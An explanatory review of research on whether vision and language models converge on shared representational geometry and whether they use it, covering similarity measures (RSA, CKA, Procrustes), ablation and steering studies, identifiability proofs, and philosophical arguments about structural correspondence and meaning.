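Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share the broad layout but arrange the details differently, though their figures suggest a more complicated pattern. Within single categories, RSA between images and text reached 77–85% of the value for two vision models. When they compared only the average of the photographs in each category, RSA was 0.79 between images and text and at least 0.94 between vision models, a ratio of about 84%. Agreement was therefore about equally good within categories and between their averages,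 and much worse only when they compared all the photographs at once. The main disagreement may be over how individual photographs relate to other categories, such as whether a particular picture of a dog is closer to the cats or to the sofas.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides newer evidence for convergence. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, or each class in an image classifier, the researchers find the internal direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They report that a rotation, fitted on a subset of the words, approximately aligns these directions across vision and language models. This seems to conflict with the weak agreement on distances in the other studies, because a rotation preserves distances. But those studies compared individual photographs and captions, while most nouns and image classes stand for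 whole kinds of things. Koepke and colleagues also found substantial agreement when comparing kinds.

### The world as the common cause

The agreement that survives these tests is unlikely to be chance, but its cause depends on the vision model. CLIP learned from captions, and models trained on ImageNet learned categories that people took from WordNet, so either could match a language model because words shaped its training too. DINOv2 was trained without labels or captions, so its agreement with a language model is better evidence that something in the photographed scenes influenced both models. For example, bridges look alike, and people write about them in similar ways.

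The agreement may still depend on people, who chose what to photograph and decided which things deserve the same name. Ramidi and Scharp's explanation, that human senses and culture shaped all the data, also predicts broad agreement of this kind. None of these studies distinguishes it from the explanation that the agreement reflects the world independently of people.

The disagreement about details is not evidence against a common cause either. In one of Koepke and colleagues' illustrations, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a photograph of a car is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Both neighbours reflect real facts about the car, so two systems can represent the world accurately and still have a low overlap if they represent different aspects of it. The low overlap is instead evidence against the one-to-one assumption, and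 so against the prediction that images and text will lead to a single representation.

The same point limits what we can confirm about a knowledge base from images. Whales and sharks look alike in photographs, and people write about both in connection with the sea, so a vision model and a language model could both place the whale near the shark. Their agreement would reflect the animals' real shape and habitat, but it would not match WordNet, which groups the whale with the mammals.

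## Whether a model uses the geometry it shares

Gemma 2 2B arranges the months in a circle, but this does not show that it uses the circle. A probe that recovers the order of the months from their positions shows only that the order is decodable. Later layers may not compute anything from those positions, and even if they do, the result might not affect Gemma's answer when someone asks which month comes three months after November.

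A match between a model's month representations and the calendar is direct evidence only that the order of the months can be decoded from them. To show that later layers use the positions of these representations, a researcher has to change the positions and check whether later activations change accordingly. The output also has to change accordingly to show that the model's answers depend on the positions. For example, if the model is asked which month is three months after November, moving November to July's position should change its answer from February to October.

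### Similarity scores and linear readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures how similar the outputs of linear readouts from two models are on average. Suppose every item has a target value, such as +1 for animals and −1 for plants. For each model, we fit a linear readout to predict the targets from the embeddings, with a penalty on large squared weights. We then multiply the two readouts' outputs item by item and add up the products. Averaging this sum over many random sets of targets and dividing by the size of each model's own outputs gives exactly linear CKA.

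With this penalty, the best readout for a list of targets z produces outputs proportional to Kz, where K is the model's centred kernel. If L is the other model's centred kernel, the agreement between the two readouts is proportional to zᵀKLz, which sums the entries of KL, each multiplied by two target values. If the targets are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the product of two different items' targets averages 0 and the square of any target averages 1. On average, only the diagonal entries of KL remain, and they add up to ⟨K, L⟩, the numerator of CKA.

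These readouts respond more strongly to directions with more variance. In the earlier rectangle, with an animal/plant side half as long as its tame/wild side, the output for animal/plant targets is a quarter as strong as the output for tame/wild targets. Ordinary regression would reproduce both sets of targets perfectly. If the penalty applies to the size of the outputs instead of the weights, the same calculation gives a version of canonical correlation, which is unaffected by the stretching.

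CKA also averages over targets, so it can be high even when two models disagree completely about one of them. Suppose two models each place dog, wolf, oak and rose at the corners of a rectangle, with the long side separating dog and wolf from oak and rose. The short side, one third as long, separates tame from wild in the first model and three-letter names (dog, oak) from four-letter names (wolf, rose) in the second. Their CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, yet no linear readout of the first model can recover any information about name length. Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the lowest agreement over all possible targets, which is 0 here.

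Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues proved that if this distance, suitably scaled, is small, the readouts must agree closely on average. The readouts can also agree closely when the distance is large, particularly if the two kernels differ along many dimensions.

Their results do not cover RSA, but *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that a full distance matrix captures the information available to any linear decoder. Euclidean distances determine the points up to rotation, reflection and shift, and a linear readout can compensate for all three. This holds for the full matrix, but a correlation of 0.7 between two matrices does not show which information the models share.

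*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity without using geometry. Two representations are similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. By that definition, a rectangle whose animal/plant side is twice as long as its other side is perfectly similar to one with those lengths reversed, although their CKA is 0.47.

These results all concern readouts that a researcher could fit. A model's own readouts are the weights of its later layers, which may not use information that a probe can easily decode.

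### Removing information about correctness

*Convergence Without Understanding*, a study from May 2026, tested whether language models use information that they appear to share. The researchers gave 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters 800 questions from four benchmarks on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of every question and trained a linear probe on these activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then applied the probe to a second model's activations to predict which questions that model would answer correctly.

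The transferred probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 55% when the researchers shuffled the labels. However, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, only about three percentage points less than the probes. The probes could have gained those points by distinguishing between benchmarks, if the models scored higher on some benchmarks than others. The paper also does not explain how a probe's weights can be applied to a second model whose coordinates differ in number from the first model's and do not correspond to them.

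To find out whether the models relied on this information, the researchers projected the directions that best predicted correctness out of the activations at one layer and counted how many answers changed. On questions that all 14 models had answered correctly, 1.5% of answers changed. There were only five such questions, which gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer.

A larger test used questions that at least 10 of the 14 models had answered correctly. In eight models, tested on 60 to 100 questions each, removing the directions changed an average of 5.5% of answers (range 3% to 7%). The researchers call the shared correctness information "epiphenomenal", meaning it is present but has little or no effect on the answers.

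The ablation is good evidence that these models' answers to fairly easy questions do not depend heavily on those directions at that layer. Other interventions can change the answers, since switching off a single attention head (one of the components that move information between tokens) changed as many as 63% of them in one model. But the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen directions, so the 5.5% change in answers could be a small effect specific to the correctness directions, or it could be what removing any directions would cause.

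The model could also have used correctness information that the ablation missed. A probe that distinguishes only right from wrong has a single list of weights, so the researchers may have removed as little as one dimension out of thousands. They do not report whether a new probe could still predict correctness afterwards, and they acknowledge that the information could be encoded nonlinearly. An earlier token may also hold a copy of the information. If a later layer can use either copy, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged, even though deleting both would change it.

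The choice of information to remove is another problem, because a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right may not help produce it. A student may know that a question is hard without using that knowledge to solve it, so erasing the knowledge would not change the answer. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about whether models use the geometry of the things a question is about, such as the positions of countries, months or animals. Removing the directions that distinguish one month from another before asking about November would test that more directly.

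The study's comparison with untrained models shows more clearly that a high score is not evidence of use. Untrained models had higher CKA with one another than trained models did, and higher nearest-neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435). An untrained model's answers are arbitrary, so its geometry can't be helping it answer correctly. The high scores probably reflect the inputs, as with the random image networks that Cui and colleagues compared. Trained models could still share and use structure that untrained models lack, despite their lower scores.

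Agreement was also slightly higher on questions that few models could answer, with a CKA of 0.897 on the hardest questions and 0.830 on the easiest. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. The differences within the four benchmarks average only about 0.02, so much of the overall difference of 0.067 may come from differences in the mix of benchmarks at each difficulty level.

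The researchers split each model's layers at the point where a probe first predicted correctness better than chance. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but reason about them differently. The models may reason differently, but a low CKA score is not enough to establish that they do.

### Similar outputs from different geometries

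*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can give almost the same outputs and still have very different geometries. The paper studies a large class of models that includes GPT-style language models and ordinary classifiers. Such a model computes a vector f(x) for each input x and has a vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of an output is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so the model favours outputs whose vectors point the same way as the input's.

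If two of these models assign exactly equal probabilities to every output, and the vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear transformation maps one model's input vectors to the other's. This is called an identifiability result because the outputs determine the representation up to a known kind of ambiguity. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether this result still holds approximately when the probabilities are nearly equal. They measured the difference between output distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

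A small example shows why the result fails. Suppose a classifier names pictures of a dog, a wolf, an oak and a rose. It places the output vectors for the four names at the corners of a square around the origin, in that order, and gives each picture a vector of length 1 that points toward the output vector for its name. A second classifier does the same but swaps the wolf and the oak, so the wolf is opposite the dog instead of next to it.

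If the output vectors have length 10, both classifiers assign a probability of about 99.99% to each picture's correct label. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01%, so the KL divergence is about 0.0005. The divergence is 0.13 at length 3 and approaches 0 as the vectors get longer. The positions of the pictures don't change with the length of the output vectors, so the RSA score between the two classifiers stays at −0.5, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

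Nielsen and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind and increased the length from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001 or lower. Two networks they trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar rearrangement. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The networks had similar test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. The researchers had also restricted the embeddings to two dimensions, which limits how many neighbours each category can have.

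Differences in geometry that don't change a model's top answer still affect the probabilities it gives to unlikely answers. When shown a dog, the first classifier in the example gives rose and wolf the highest probabilities among the wrong answers, while the second gives rose and oak the highest. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance between output distributions, based on how log-probabilities vary, which gives unlikely outputs more weight. They proved that two models must have similar representations if this distance is very small, but the CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the proof to apply. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and also had more similar representations.

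These results cover only the last layer before the output, so they don't directly explain the low CKA across the later layers in the May 2026 study. Those models also differed widely in accuracy, from 24.5% to 70.9%, and their computations may well have differed too. The proof does show that a model can score low against a knowledge base and still answer correctly. The second classifier names all four pictures correctly, even though its geometry conflicts with the taxonomy by placing the dog nearer to the oak than to the wolf.

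### Water words and temperatures

Cowley and colleagues studied a geometry that looks useful for answering questions about water temperature. To give the temperature of boiling water, a model has to relate words for states of water to numbers, which would be easier if it arranged both in the same way. Gemma 2 2B does arrange them in much the same way, with the rank correlation of 0.62 reported earlier, against 0.31 for shuffled labels.

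The two arrangements hardly share any directions. The step from icy to boiling water and the step from 1 to 100 °C should both mean "warmer", but the average cosine between such matching steps was only 0.07. Two sets can have the same internal distances without sharing directions. If the water words lie along one axis of a graph and the numbers along the other, both spaced by temperature, the distances within the two sets are identical but the two "warmer" directions are at right angles. The real sets are less tidy, since even within the water words the steps had an average cosine of only 0.16.

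A low cosine is also evidence against the simplest explanation of the match, that both sets vary along one common temperature direction. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and found that "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features. The match in arrangement appeared at all nine layers they tested, with Fahrenheit as well as Celsius, and in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

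They found similar matches for three metaphors, such as argument as war, where "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The result for ideas and food was fragile, because it was no longer significant at layer 10 after they removed one pair with an ineffective vector. Five professions with matching roles, such as doctor and patient or lawyer and client, mostly failed the test, and only two of the ten pairs of professions beat their shuffled scores.

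Cowley and colleagues suggest that models keep related domains in similar arrangements because this makes comparisons efficient. If the water words and the temperatures have the same shape, one simple map, such as a rotation, can take any word to its temperature. Using a separate direction for each link would take up much more of the space.

The study contains some evidence that the individual vectors affect what the model writes. The researchers added each vector to Gemma's activations as it generated text, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for whether the intended concept appeared and the text stayed fluent and relevant. The average score for water words was between 1.09 and 1.70, depending on the layer. For Celsius temperatures it was between 0.19 and 0.50, so many of those vectors barely influenced the output.

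But steering with one vector at a time does not test whether the relations among vectors matter. Adding the "steam" vector might make Gemma write about steam regardless of where that vector lay relative to "ice" and "rain". The researchers say that evidence that the model uses these relations would have to come from its circuits, the components that carry out a computation, and that they have no such evidence. They cite work by Gurnee and others in which attention heads line up two distant curves before comparing them as part of a counting task. Finding heads that do the same for water and temperature would show that later computation uses the arrangement.

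Without evidence that a model uses the geometry two domains share, the statistics of text are enough to explain the similarity. Words for ice and low temperatures both occur in writing about winter, and words for steam and high temperatures both occur in writing about kitchens and engines. The co-occurrence theory predicts that the two domains will have similar arrangements in such cases, whether or not the model ever compares them.

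### An intervention on capital cities

An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, discussed in Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), comes closer to showing that a model uses the geometry. They gave language models an example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. They found that certain layers add a particular vector to the model's activations, and that the model answers "Warsaw" with this vector and "Poland" without it.

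The researchers then added the vector from the Polish case while the model was processing other countries. This turned China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu. But it often moved the right capital up the model's ranking without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it did nothing. Even so, the experiment shows the model's answers depending on a relation between positions in the space, namely the step from a country to its capital.

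That is still not evidence that the model uses the distances that RSA compares. A model could rely on the step from Poland to Warsaw even if none of its computations depend on whether Poland's embedding is closer to Slovakia's than to Peru's. Williams says more generally that researchers have to test each kind of relation separately.

### Structural similarity and content

Whether a model uses a geometry also matters for the philosophical question of whether its internal states can be about anything outside text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can impersonate one of the speakers. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus still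 doesn't know what "coconut" means, because nothing connects the signal to coconuts.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers who compared language models with Wikidata, has proposed structural similarity as the missing connection. As Williams describes the argument, the relations among a model's representations can mirror the relations among things in the world, which is a reason to say that the representations are about those things. The octopus could then represent coconuts without direct contact with them. Similarly, a person can recognise an unlabelled outline of a coast as Norway from its shape alone.

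In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to relying on structure alone. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman argued that any collection with enough members can be given any structure, because we are free to choose the relations. For example, suppose four coins are labelled dog, wolf, oak and rose, and "related" is defined as belonging to one of two pairs, dog and wolf or oak and rose. The coins then have the same structure as the taxonomy, but they do not represent animals and plants.

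Søgaard's side can reasonably reply that researchers who use RSA or Procrustes alignment do not choose relations so freely. They fix the measure of distance and the pairing of words with entities before computing a score, and most shuffled pairings score much lower. In the Wikidata study, the rotation also helped to locate words that were not used to fit it, whereas a similar test would fail on the coins.

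However, fixing the pairing in advance assumes part of what needs explaining. Researchers match the vector for "dog" with the Wikidata entry for dogs because English speakers use the word for dogs. Structure alone may not determine the match. For example, a perfect circle of 12 months looks the same after any of 24 rotations and reflections, so its shape can't identify which point is January. Links to other concepts, such as snow and Christmas, would break the symmetry, and a defender of Søgaard can argue that the whole network of concepts has few symmetries or none.

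A second difficulty is that the same geometry can match several structures at once, even if the pairing is unique. Williams gives the example of colour. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the representations of colour words in BERT and two related models had a modest but significant match with the perceptual colour space CIELAB. But the statistics of colour words also match the perceived colours. The model may rely only on its match with these statistics, which would make its match with the colours a side effect.

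In response to such problems, Nicholas Shea argues that a correspondence gives a representation its content only if the system exploits it. His standard example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so their connections mirror the layout of the surroundings. According to several models of navigation, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal. If so, this correspondence explains why the rat reaches its goal.

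Williams draws two tests from this requirement. The first is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to respond to the internal relation. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and their shades happened to mirror some pattern in the world, the shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. The second is success relevance, which requires the system to do better at its task because the internal relations match the outside ones. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

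The experiment on capital cities is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Success relevance is harder to show for a text-only model, because it depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

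Williams suggests deciding whether a model's task is about text or the world by looking at what training rewarded, much as Shea does with natural selection and learning in animals. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights according to whether it predicted the next token, even if the text is false, which favours the view that the task is about text. Fine-tuning on human feedback, however, can reward an answer for being right about the world, because people judge answers partly by what they mean. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world if a structural match explains their success on tasks of this kind, and he treats this as an open empirical question.

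Someone sympathetic to Bender and Koller can object that human feedback rewards what raters believe, and that raters who had not heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw". Someone sympathetic to Søgaard can object that the Kraków case depends on a brief gap between the facts and the text, since people will write about the new capital and a model trained on the new text will predict "Kraków". On that view, the world explains why a prediction succeeds, through what people write. Shea's frog suggests a possible answer, since its disposition to snap at small dark things persisted because those things were usually food. But it is unclear whether the equivalent of food for a language model is the fact or the sentence that states it.

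Neuroscientists face a similar problem with RSA, and some of their arguments for using it also apply to models. RSA on a brain scan shows that a pattern of activity contains certain relations, but not that another part of the brain uses them. The evidence for use is stronger if the geometry also predicts behaviour. In 2014, Ian Charest and colleagues found that differences between people in the brain's geometry for familiar objects predicted differences in how they judged the objects' similarity. That result is still a correlation, but psychologists have long inferred mental representations from less direct evidence. In 1971, for example, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler used the time people took to compare drawings of objects at different angles as evidence that people rotate images in their minds.

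Inferences like these are reasonable when nobody can intervene precisely on the system. In an artificial network, researchers can change any activation, so they have less reason to stop at a correlation. To test whether a model uses its match with a taxonomy, they could move the vector for "whale" from near the sharks to near the dolphins, changing its other properties as little as possible, and then ask the model whether whales breathe air or have gills. If the model's answers became more accurate, and moves of the same size in random directions had no such effect, that would be evidence that its answers depend on the vector's position.
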